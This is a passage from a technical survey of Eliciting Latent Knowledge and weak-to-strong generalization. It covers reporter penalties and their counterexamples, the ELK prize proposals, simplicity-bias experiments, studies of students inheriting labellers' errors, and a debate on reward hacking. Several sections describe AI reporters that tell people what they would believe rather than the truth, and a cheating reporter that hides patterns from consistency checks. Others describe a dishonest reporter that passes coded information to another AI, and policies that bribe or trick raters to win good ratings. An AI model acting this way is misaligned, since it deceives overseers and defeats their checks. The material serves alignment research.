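The second penalty is on computing time. A simulator has to work through the person's whole model to answer even one question, whereas a translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached. This advantage could last as predictors grow, because harder predictions leave more conclusions to reuse. The counterexample combines a predictor with so many variables, say 10¹³, that even looking things up is slow, with training questions that people can answer by fairly easy reasoning. Adding very hard questions may not help. If the answer depends on breaking a code, for example, the translator and simulator may both fail. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as less conclusive than the first, since a clever choice of questions might still give the translator a lasting advantage.

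Another approach is to penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The penalty counts all the computation used to produce the variables that the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own. A simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, whereas a translator needs only what happens to the diamond, which is computed earlier. Suppose that a thief hides the theft behind a screen that later rips. The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen rips in view of the camera.

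A penalty on computation time can fail when the thief is more careful. Suppose the thief first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and steals the diamond only if the tampering works. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, what the person will believe is settled, but the theft is not. A reporter can then sometimes finish sooner than an honest one by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that the person will think it is. The penalty rewards this shortcut if it ever saves time in training.

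The fourth idea relies on the translator working with only one particular predictor. A translator might look for the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. A simulator reads only the video, so it works with every predictor that represents video in the same way. Training could therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, and the Game of Life shows that a world with a vast number of cells can run on three rules.

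The last penalty is for inconsistency between answers about different cases, and Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example. Some vault plans repeatedly access one location in memory. In 49 percent of these cases this corrupts the camera, and in 1 percent the vault really stops the thief. The predictor has learned both rates. A person notices the memory access but thinks it harmless, and puts the chance of tampering at only 1 percent. The diamond will look safe about half the time. Whenever it does, a simulator follows the person's reasoning and treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely. Over all these cases it reports tampering 25 percent of the time and a safe diamond 25 percent of the time, but both together only 0.5 percent of the time. If the two reports were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6 percent of cases. The translator's answers contain no such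 pattern, so training could penalise it.

A cheating reporter could start from the simulator's answers, look for suspicious patterns of this kind, and adjust the answers to hide them. To do this, it would need to know where the person's expectations are wrong. A model only twice as complex as the person's might reveal most of those errors, without the need to run the whole predictor many times. If the predictor were a trillion times larger, the extra computation would be trivial by comparison. Christiano and colleagues say that this reply is far from conclusive and that some consistency check may still give an honest reporter a large speed advantage. Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 percent.

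### The prize proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose better approaches. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. Most proposals explored approaches that its researchers had already considered, and the researchers had counterexamples for every main family of approaches.

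Several entrants wanted to penalise any reporter from which another model could easily learn to predict people, since a simulator must contain a model of people. The commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly suggested removing, during training, concepts of what people say. A simulator with scrambled workings would avoid the entrants' penalty, because unscrambling it is harder than learning to predict people from scratch. It still gives the same answers, and if simulation is much simpler than translation, it can be simpler than a translator even when scrambled.

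Sam Marks proposed requiring answers to change smoothly as the situation changes. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until at the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and a translator reports both, but a simulator reports the ninth and then reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth. To penalise this jump, training needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious measure is how similar the predictor's internal states are. This fails if the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" would barely change the state but would make it describe a very different situation.

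The largest group of winners would reward a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, because true answers should be more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. However, a dishonest reporter could answer questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, in a code that conveys as much information as possible to the other AI.

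One family of entries would train a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with a reporter that differs as little as possible from the one before. This is close to what many machine-learning researchers expect to happen anyway. For a very simple predictor, translation may well be the simplest rule. After that, updating the translator should always take a smaller change than switching to simulation, so a reporter that starts out honest would stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modelling the world, as if one that modelled single cells in the Game of Life began to model moving objects as well. The reporter then needs a second translator, and adding a simulator for just that part may be a smaller change. The reporter could then be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor happens to represent them.

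The scrambled simulator and the mixed reporter both depend on the premise that simulation is much simpler than translation. The contest was therefore a strict test of whether a proposal works in every conceivable case, but it provided almost no evidence about how often that premise is true.

### Simplicity bias in real networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured how strongly ordinary networks are biased towards simple rules. They repeatedly gave random weights to a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. Those inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ functions that assign a yes or a no to each combination. Simple functions turned up many times, whereas the same function would almost never turn up twice if all were equally likely. The probability of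 a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

That result concerns untrained networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues combined this initial preference with a measure of how well each function fits the data, and accurately predicted which functions networks would learn on similar small problems. They also weakened the preference by starting from more widely spread weights, so its strength depends on engineers' choices.

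If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, a rule 20 bits shorter than its rival is about a million times more likely. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found a nearly as one-sided preference in trained networks. They joined images of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of cars or trucks, so that either half was enough to determine the label. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about chance, although the photographs still determined the label.

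So if one of two rules is clearly simpler for a network, the network will probably learn that one. None of these experiments shows whether a concept or a labeller's judgement is simpler, and the answer may differ between networks. Marty and colleagues measured a rule's simplicity by the extra loss that builds up while a network learns it. By that measure, a rule is simpler for a network that already has the parts for it.

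Suppose that a pretrained model has a million internal features that a reporter could read, and that one tracks whether the diamond is there while another tracks whether a person would say it is. Picking one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the two rules are equally simple and a bias towards simplicity favours neither. A few systematic errors in the labels would then be enough to favour the rule that predicts the labeller. If the model spreads the fact about the diamond over ten features, picking them out takes about 200 bits, and the bias favours predicting the labeller even when the labels are perfect. If the model instead has no ready-made feature for people's opinions about vaults, the bias favours reporting whether the diamond is there.

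Finding a feature that fits human labels doesn't show whether a model has learned the concept or the labellers' judgement of it. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) looked for human wellbeing in language models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text. The researchers reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions, sometimes just one, and tested whether these were enough to classify examples correctly. This is a sensible test of Wentworth's claim that such concepts have simple representations. But the correct classifications came from human judgements, so a dimension that represents what people say about wellbeing could pass as easily as one that represents wellbeing.

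There is reason to expect language models in particular to represent opinions well, since they are trained largely to predict what people write. This training also gives them some distinctions that are very unlike human ones. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* notes that one common scheme for dividing text into units has four unrelated units for "tree", depending on capitals and spaces, while the word's different meanings share those units.

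The preference for speed is harder to assess. A standard language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. This limits how much reasoning it can do at each step but doesn't reward it for doing less, so a slow simulator has no disadvantage within that limit. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can exceed the limit, so it needs a quick rule even less.

Researchers could in principle find out which is easier for a given model to learn by training one reporter on the truth and another on people's judgements, then comparing the losses each accumulates, as Marty and colleagues did. The first reporter would need correct labels for cases that fool people. Researchers can get these in artificial tasks, where they know the truth because they built the task, but the result may not carry over to a model that represents the real vault in terms nobody has identified.

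## What a strong learner inherits from a weaker labeller

Arguments about simplicity don't settle whether a real model will learn the concept or the labeller's judgement, but researchers can test this if they have a labeller whose mistakes they know and a learner that could do better. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model, the student, trains on the answers of a weaker one, its supervisor. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can check whether the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor or copies the supervisor's mistakes.

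### Training a large model on a small model's answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The researchers fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset with correct labels, then use it to label the other half. They fine-tune a much larger model on those labels. They also fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its accuracy is the ceiling. The small model stands in for people, and the large one for a future system whose work people cannot reliably judge.

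They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a model's accuracy on correctly labelled test cases. If the supervisor gets 60 percent right, the student 70 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the PGR is 50 percent. As EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out, a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, would score zero.

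Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels.

| Task | What the labels record | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
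| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% for some students only slightly stronger than their supervisors |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Which of two replies people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Student models outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. The results were weakest in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. Even the labels treated as correct in that task recorded only what people preferred.

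The students had limited data and trained only briefly, so they did not imitate their supervisors perfectly, but they still copied some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising repeated examples. On the language tasks, stopping each student's training when its accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

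Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. They also warn that their results may be too optimistic, because a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting people's mistakes, whereas GPT-4 was not trained to predict the mistakes of a small language model.

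Another worry is that the large models did well because they had already read human discussions of similar questions. The researchers tested this by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a student built on a network trained on unlabelled images. AlexNet classified 56.6 percent of the images correctly, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling model 74.9 percent, which gives a PGR of about 42 percent. Earlier exposure to human answers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

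A student may also represent correct answers that it doesn't give. On some of the language tasks, fine-tuning the large model on the weak labels, despite their errors, made correct answers easier to read from its internal activity. Simple probes of that activity, trained on correct labels, were 72 percent accurate before the fine-tuning and 78 percent accurate afterwards. The 78 percent was noticeably better than the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's own answers.

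### A loss that favours the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by changing the loss. Let w be the supervisor's probability of "yes", and let s be the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Instead of training the student to match w, they trained it to match

(1 − α)·w + α·s.

For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. At 0.75, if the supervisor is certain of "yes" and the student leans towards "no", the target probability of "yes" is 0.25, so the target is still "no". Once α exceeds one half, the target matches the student's answer whenever the two disagree, however confident the supervisor is.

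This confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent when the weakest supervisor was paired with the strongest student. According to OpenAI's summary, a GPT-4 model trained this way with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Most of the improvement came from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few settings, the student agreed with the truth more often than with the labels it was trained on.

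The method preserves whatever the student leans towards early in training, whether that is the truth or what a person would say, and these tasks could not expose this weakness. The researchers also set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch were "yes", because they had balanced their datasets. The owner of the vault can't set the threshold this way, because they don't know what share of the diamonds are missing.

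Other remedies helped only on some tasks or not at all. Training a chain of gradually larger models, each on the labels of the one before, helped in chess but did little for the other tasks. In reward modelling, first fine-tuning the student on the text of the replies, without the preferences, raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Stronger weight penalties did not help significantly. Adding random noise to the supervisor's labels made students imitate them less closely, especially early in training, but did not improve the students' final accuracy. This is mild evidence against trying to reach Wentworth's window by making labels noisier.

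### Inherited and filtered error

Part of the explanation for these gains is exact in a simple case, where the student combines a fixed set of features, has unlimited data, and trains to minimise squared error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out what such a student learns from a supervisor's mistakes.

Let the number f(x) be the correct answer for input x, and let g(x) = f(x) + e(x) be the supervisor's answer, where e is the supervisor's error. Let ‖h‖² be the average of h(x)² over all inputs, so ‖e‖² is the supervisor's mean squared error. For any function h, let Ph be the closest function that the student can produce, and let Qh = h − Ph be the remainder. The average product of Ph and Qh is zero, so ‖h‖² = ‖Ph‖² + ‖Qh‖², as in Pythagoras's theorem.

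A student trained on g ends at Pg, which equals Pf + Pe. The truth is Pf + Qf, so the student's error is Pe − Qf. These two parts are also at right angles, which gives

student's squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²,

supervisor's squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖².

The student inherits Pe, the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, and filters out Qe, the part that it can't. Its squared error also includes ‖Qf‖², from the part of the truth it can't represent, which would remain even with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor if ‖Qe‖² is larger than ‖Qf‖².

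In the two-parameter model of the vault, how much of the labeller's error the student inherits depends on a single feature. The correct answer is +1 or −1, and the labeller wrongly records +1 for the 2 percent of clips that have a screen. The labeller is off by 2 on those clips, so its mean squared error is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. A student whose only feature is the correct answer will multiply that feature by 0.96, which gives it a squared error of 0.0016 and the right sign on every clip. If the student also has a feature for the screen, it can represent the labeller's error completely, so it inherits the full 0.08 and is wrong on every clip that has a screen.

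The extra feature makes the student more capable but less accurate. In this theory, a student avoids the labeller's errors because it cannot represent them. If it can represent every function, Qe is zero and it reproduces the labeller exactly. A useful student therefore has features that can represent the truth but not the labeller's mistakes.

Two supervisors with the same average accuracy can have very different effects. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the student has a squared error of 2 even with correct labels. Each case in the example has two supervisors, with squared errors of 8 and 2.

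| | Student cannot represent the large error | Student can represent the large error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' average error | 5 | 5 |
| Error inherited from the supervisor with error 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Error inherited from the supervisor with error 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average inherited error | 1 | 4 |
| Student's average error | 3 | 6 |

On average, the students do better than their supervisors by 2 in the first case and worse by 1 in the second. Choosing the most accurate supervisor would be a mistake in the first case, because the student inherits none of the error of the supervisor whose error is 8. In a simulated group of supervisors, Li and Cai found that the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure. They did not test how often real supervisors behave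 like this.

If the student can represent the truth, the identity also gives a way to measure improvement without knowing the correct answers. In that case, Qf is zero and Qe is the difference between the supervisor's labels and the student's answers, so the improvement equals the average squared disagreement between the two. But a student that cannot represent the truth also disagrees with good labels, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether the student has improved on its supervisor or failed to fit good labels.

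### Making the errors easy to copy

Burns and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this theory. They extracted features of science questions from a mid-sized language model and trained simple linear classifiers on them. Each supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. When trained on a supervisor's labels, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead made the same number of labels wrong at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added errors, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

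The pattern of errors mattered for whole language models too. The researchers made the same share of correct labels wrong in several different ways, and the PGR varied enormously. When the errors were on the longest questions, which a model can easily recognise, students began copying them much sooner than they copied a weak model's natural errors. Students often kept improving throughout training if the errors were random.

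In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question, so the student could match the supervisor's labels by copying that verdict. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80 percent to about 5 percent, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

This test is a limiting case, because no real labeller writes the answer into the question. A model that already represents what a person would say lies somewhere between this case and the original experiment. The test is still the best evidence here about the human simulator, because it changed only how easy the labeller was to predict. The students were the same kind of model and had the same knowledge of the subject.

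### Students that can represent every error

A large network can usually compute anything that a small one can, so inability to represent errors can't explain every gain. Other theories rely on limits in training. Many of them concern linear students, which learn a set of separate patterns at different speeds. Let ψ measure how strongly the student's features express a pattern, and let k be the fraction of that pattern in the labels that the student keeps. If the truth contains an amount f of the pattern and the supervisor's error adds an amount e, the student's error in that pattern is

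k·e − (1 − k)·f.

In the earlier identity, k was always 0 or 1. With a weight penalty of strength λ, k is ψ/(ψ + λ). If training stops at time t instead, k is 1 − exp(−ψt). In both cases, the student keeps more of the patterns that its features express strongly.

#### Stronger regularisation

Suppose the truth is one unit of a pattern with ψ = 1, the supervisor's error is one unit of a pattern with ψ = 0.01, and λ = 0.1. The student keeps 91 percent of the truth and 9 percent of the error, so its squared error is about 0.017, compared with the supervisor's 1. If both patterns had ψ = 1, the student's squared error would be 0.83.

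Moniri and Hassani proved that a student can beat its supervisor in this way if the supervisor had too little regularisation and so fitted noise. This can happen even if the student is able to represent all of that noise. In the example, shrinking both patterns equally lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.83, so the noise doesn't have to lie in patterns that the student's features express weakly. The penalty removes much more of the error when it does, so a student that strongly represents "this would fool a person" would keep more of the vault labeller's mistakes.

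A penalised student can also be more accurate when trained on wrong labels than on right ones. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the true answer is 1 and the student halves every label. The student therefore answers correctly if the supervisor's label is 2, but answers one half if the label is correct. Beating the supervisor is weak evidence that regularisation has separated truth from error, because the student's error may have cancelled the supervisor's.

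#### Early stopping and quadratic improvement

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the second layer. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and is as accurate as its size permits. The student has unlimited neurons and labels, so it can represent the supervisor's errors, and it reproduces the supervisor if training continues indefinitely.

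If it stops at the right time, its error can scale as the square of the supervisor's. Suppose the truth is a single pattern of size 1 and the supervisor's squared error is ε. In the paper's formulas, this error has two parts:

ε = ε² + ε(1 − ε).

The first part arises because supervisors of this size understate the true pattern by a fraction ε on average. The second is spurious detail that varies between supervisors, mostly in fine patterns that the student learns slowly. If the student stops training after learning the main pattern but before learning this detail, its error is roughly ε². If the supervisor's squared error is 1 percent, the student's is on the order of 0.01 percent. Oliveira and Paquette also show that no stopping time can do better than ε², whatever the true pattern is. These results assume that a simplified formula accurately describes the random networks. Their simulations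 support this assumption, but they have not proved it.

The student improves less when the truth is more complicated. In one example, the student takes so long to learn a small, fine part of the truth that it also copies the supervisor's errors about the main part, and its lowest error scales as ε to the power 5/3. In another, the supervisor is too small to learn the fine part at all. Oliveira and Paquette conclude that the student "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent", and stopping early reduces its error by at most a constant factor.

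This theory is the most favourable for a student that can represent every error, but it depends on the errors being scattered over fine patterns that the student learns late. The vault labeller's errors instead form one coherent pattern, which a capable student may learn early.

#### Correcting labels before copying them

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small nonlinear network, the student, trained on labels from a linear network, the supervisor. Each example contains signs of its class, such as a dog's face or tail, and irrelevant noise. Some signs are easy to learn and others are hard. The supervisor does no better than chance on examples with only hard signs, although the student could in principle classify every example correctly.

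Examples with both kinds of sign make the improvement possible. The supervisor labels them using the easy sign, and the student learns from those labels what the hard sign means. The student can then correct the supervisor on examples that have only the hard sign. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) had already identified the share of these overlapping examples as the property of the data that drives the gains.

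Oh and colleagues proved that, given plenty of data, the student can reach almost zero test error while still disagreeing with many of the supervisor's labels. When they continued training until it fitted every label, its test error rose to about the supervisor's. With less data, even a student that fits every wrong label can remain accurate, because it uses irrelevant noise to memorise the exceptions, but this memorisation becomes harmful if the dataset is too small.

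The student in this theory can represent the supervisor's errors, since it eventually fits them all. The proof assumes that overlapping examples are much more common than examples with only hard signs, and that the supervisor is right by luck about half of the examples with only hard signs. The vault meets the first condition if most thefts are visible. The predictor's internal trace of a theft is then a hard sign, and a reporter could learn its meaning from thefts that the camera also shows. But the vault fails the second condition, because its labeller records "yes" for every hidden theft. A student with enough data can therefore learn the exception "a trace of theft, but nothing on camera, means yes".

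#### Too few labels to copy everything

Zeinalpour and Najafi's *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes all of these advantages. The student and supervisor are linear models with the same features and training rule, and neither uses a penalty or early stopping. The student can still outperform the supervisor if it is trained on a suitable number of labels.

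Suppose the model has p parameters and the student sees m labelled inputs, where m is smaller than p. Many settings of the parameters fit the labels perfectly, and training selects the smallest one. That solution keeps only the part of the supervisor's parameters that the m inputs determine. This acts as a filter like the one in Li and Cai's identity, but it comes from having too few labels rather than too few features. When m reaches p, the filter disappears and the student reproduces its supervisor.

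Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the range of label counts m for which a student outperforms its weaker supervisor. The range is limited because a student with too few labels fails to learn the truth and one with too many inherits the supervisor's noise. Depending on the noise and the inputs, the range can be a single interval, two separate intervals or every m below p. If the student also has more features than its supervisor, whichever is scarcer, labels or features, determines how much error it filters out. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a similar finding by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in trained language models, where adding labels from the weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage.

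This result does apply to a student that can represent every error, but only while labels are scarce. Like Wentworth's window, it implies that developers should stop collecting labels at a point they can't locate without knowing the truth.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Developers can discard the labels most likely to be wrong instead of limiting how closely a student fits the full set. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5 to 20 percent of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the supervisor was about 60 percent accurate, but stopped helping once its accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent.

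Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge the weak model's answers by its internal activity instead of its stated confidence. They give the weak model questions with known answers and train a small network to predict, from the weak model's last layer, whether its answer is correct. They then apply this trust function to the weak model's answers on other datasets and train the student on the highest-scoring ones.

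For multiple-choice questions, they trained the trust function on one general-knowledge dataset and applied it to five others. With their smallest Qwen3 model as supervisor, 98 percent of the labels the function selected were correct. The table compares training on randomly chosen weak labels, trusted weak labels and the same number of correct labels. The OLMo2 students' supervisor was 43.1 percent accurate, and the Qwen3 students' supervisor was 52.6 percent accurate.

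| Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Across the eight pairs of models, trusted labels did significantly better than correct labels in one case and about equally well in five. They also beat simpler selection methods. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student scored 75.1 percent with labels selected by the supervisor's confidence, 76.7 percent with answers on which two weak models agreed, and 78.4 percent with labels selected by an existing reward model.

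These figures also show a problem with PGR. Before any training, that OLMo2 student was already far more accurate than its supervisor, so its PGR would have been about 81 percent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the untrained student's accuracy. By that measure, random weak labels recovered 12 percent of what correct labels would have added, and trusted labels recovered 96 percent. The baseline matters for the earlier results too, because Burns and colleagues found that some chess students did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

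The advantage was smaller in mathematics. The supervisor solved about 4 percent of a set of competition problems, and only 69 percent of the trusted labels were correct. An 8-billion-parameter student went from 18.9 percent to 26.6 percent with trusted labels, compared with 26.0 percent with random weak labels and 27.4 percent with correct ones. A supervisor this weak can't have taught the student much mathematics, so most of the improvement probably came from bringing out abilities the student already had.

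Trust functions work well when people have correct answers to similar questions, but they became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. In the vault example, the correct answers would have to include thefts that fool the camera. If the same labeller supplied the answers, the trust function would learn to recognise when the weak model agrees with that labeller, and it would rate the mistaken "yes" on a screen clip as trustworthy.

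Even a perfect trust function has a drawback, because the labels it discards tend to come from hard cases. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy chess puzzles, all correctly labelled. Fine-tuning improved the models' performance on somewhat harder puzzles but worsened it on the hardest ones. In the vault, a perfect trust function would remove every screen clip the labeller had mislabelled. The human simulator and the direct translator would then fit the remaining labels equally well, so which one the student learned would again depend on its inductive bias.

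## Experiments in which the truth and the labels come apart

In the weak-supervisor experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. The writer Zack Davis and John Wentworth have argued at length online about whether to expect the same when the labellers are people. They conducted part of the argument through two invented characters. Davis wrote for Simplicia, who is hopeful about current methods, and Wentworth wrote for Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. (Wentworth added that he would not necessarily say everything Doomimir says.)

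### Reasoning with human concepts or about human raters

Both learners go back to Christiano's 2015 essay on two kinds of generalisation. Suppose a system is labelling videos, and one shows only a sign offering $100 to anyone who classifies the video as an apple. A system that predicts a person's answer might say "apple", but one that matches videos to descriptions, roughly as a person's brain does, would not.

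Simplicia concedes that a search through all possible programs for the one that earns the most reward would find one that only tries to seize the reward button. But developers instead train a model on a vast amount of text and then adjust it slightly, with a penalty for moving too far, and she thinks these details could make a large difference. She believes today's language models reason with human concepts and do not reason about their raters. When Davis asked GPT-4 how an AI might obtain good ratings, bribing the rater was seventh on its list of eight ideas. GPT-4 could describe the strategy but did not offer bribes itself.

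Doomimir replies that bribes are rare because they work badly. Wentworth recalls a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to get a partner to open a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. As far as he remembers, only two people succeeded. One paid a dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. He expects models to succeed in similar ways, by repeating a falsehood that raters believe or by giving detailed citations that nobody has time to check. Developers would not notice these failures, so they would not fix them. Wentworth also thinks pretraining on human writing makes raters' mistakes easier to predict, so it doesn't protect against the problem.

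Davis and Wentworth also disagreed about evidence. Davis pointed to OpenAI's summarisation experiment, but Wentworth objected that it measured success only by what people preferred. He wanted tests that score a model against something better than the labels it was trained on.

The weak-supervisor experiments meet that standard, but they did not end the argument. Wentworth estimated from the graphs for one setting that the supervisor was right on 60 percent of questions, and that the student agreed with it on 90 percent of those and 70 percent of the rest. By these rough figures, the student was wrong on 34 percent of all questions, including 28 percent on which it shared the supervisor's mistake. Wentworth attributed the whole 28 percent to copying. Another participant replied that a student trained on perfect labels would get some of the same questions wrong because they are hard. If that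 student missed half of the questions the supervisor got wrong (an invented figure), copying would account for only 8 of the 28 percentage points.

Another participant suggested that if the labeller stays the same while the student grows, accuracy should rise and then level off, provided that developers stop training at the right moment. Accuracy could fall if, as models get larger, the speed at which they learn the labeller's errors increases faster than the speed at which they learn the task. An experiment could settle the dispute by changing only the model's size and measuring how both speeds change.

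Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of system as one. A predictor of labels judges cases that someone else has chosen, so it repeats a labeller's mistake only when one of those cases involves that mistake. A policy trained to obtain good ratings produces the cases itself, and training strengthens whatever the raters approve. The predictor may call the $100 sign an apple when shown it, but a policy can learn to make the sign in order to get a good rating. Evidence that predictors resist wrong labels therefore gives only limited reassurance about policies.

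### Image classifiers that agree with wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimate that 3.3 percent of labels are wrong in ten common test sets. They used trained classifiers to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged example to five paid workers. On ImageNet, the workers settled on a different label for 1,428 of the 50,000 test images. Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 existing classifiers on these images against both the original wrong labels and the corrections.

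| Classifier | Rank on the wrong labels | Rank on the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 1st | 29th |
| Xception | 2nd | 24th |
| ResNet-50 | 20th | 2nd |
| ResNet-18 | 34th | 1st |

NASNet-large, a far more powerful classifier than ResNet-18, had learned to reproduce the mistakes of ImageNet's labellers on images that were not in its training data. Correcting the labels barely changed the rankings over the whole test set, because the images with corrected labels made up only 2.9 percent of those with a settled label. If that share rose to about 9 percent, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 in true accuracy, although ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels.

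This is the best evidence for Wentworth's claim among the experiments on classifiers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of network size. The more powerful networks also had newer designs, which their designers may have chosen because they scored well on the faulty test labels. Northcutt and colleagues say they cannot separate this explanation from the possibility that the more powerful networks fit the errors in the training data more closely.

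A ResNet-50 flagged the suspicious labels and supplied the alternative that workers could accept, so the corrected labels were largely its predictions. That probably explains much of ResNet-50's rise, and it may have helped ResNet-18, which has a similar design, but it doesn't explain why ResNet-18 finished above ResNet-50. The same trend appeared among 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10, but there the workers agreed on a correction for only 18 images, which is too few to be strong evidence.

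### Recognising the annotator

A model can copy one person's habits more precisely if it can identify who produced each example. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this with BERT-base, a small language model by present standards, on three language datasets for which paid workers had written the questions or sentences.

In the first experiment, the model received each annotator's identity as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 percent, could have been due to chance.

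They then removed the writers' identities and trained the model to identify the writer from the text. For the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA, it achieved F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. It scored 0.8 for the person who had written 24 percent of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the most productive of MNLI's 380 contributors.

A model that relies on authors' habits should do worse on examples by authors it wasn't trained on. Geva and colleagues held out all the examples by five less productive authors at a time, and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on a random set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by between 12 and 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets, it fell for only about half of the groups. To check whether some authors wrote harder questions, the researchers moved a small share of a productive author's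 examples into the training set. Accuracy on that author's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so much of the difficulty came from the model's unfamiliarity with the author.

These results show that even a modest model can detect who wrote an example and use that information. The annotators had written the text as well as the answers, which left far more clues than ticking a box would. Their answers may also have been correct, in which case a model that exploited their habits was learning a shortcut to the right answer rather than an error. Geva and colleagues used only one size of model, so they could not tell whether larger models rely on such clues more.

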